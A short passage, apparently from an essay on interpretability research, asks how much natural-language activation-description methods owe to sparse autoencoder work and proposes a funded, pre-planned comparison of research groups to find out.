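It would also help to know how much the newer methods owe to SAEs. NLAs share their training objective with SAEs but also build on earlier work on training language models to describe activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time. If people could have developed NLAs without the SAE research, the value of that research must come mostly from the features themselves and what they helped people find.

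The most direct evidence would come from a comparison planned in advance. When the next promising method appears, a funder could pay some groups to develop it and others to look for the simplest method that does the same job, then compare their findings after a year or two. Both sets of groups would need the same computing power and access to models, and only the laboratories can provide access to the most capable ones.
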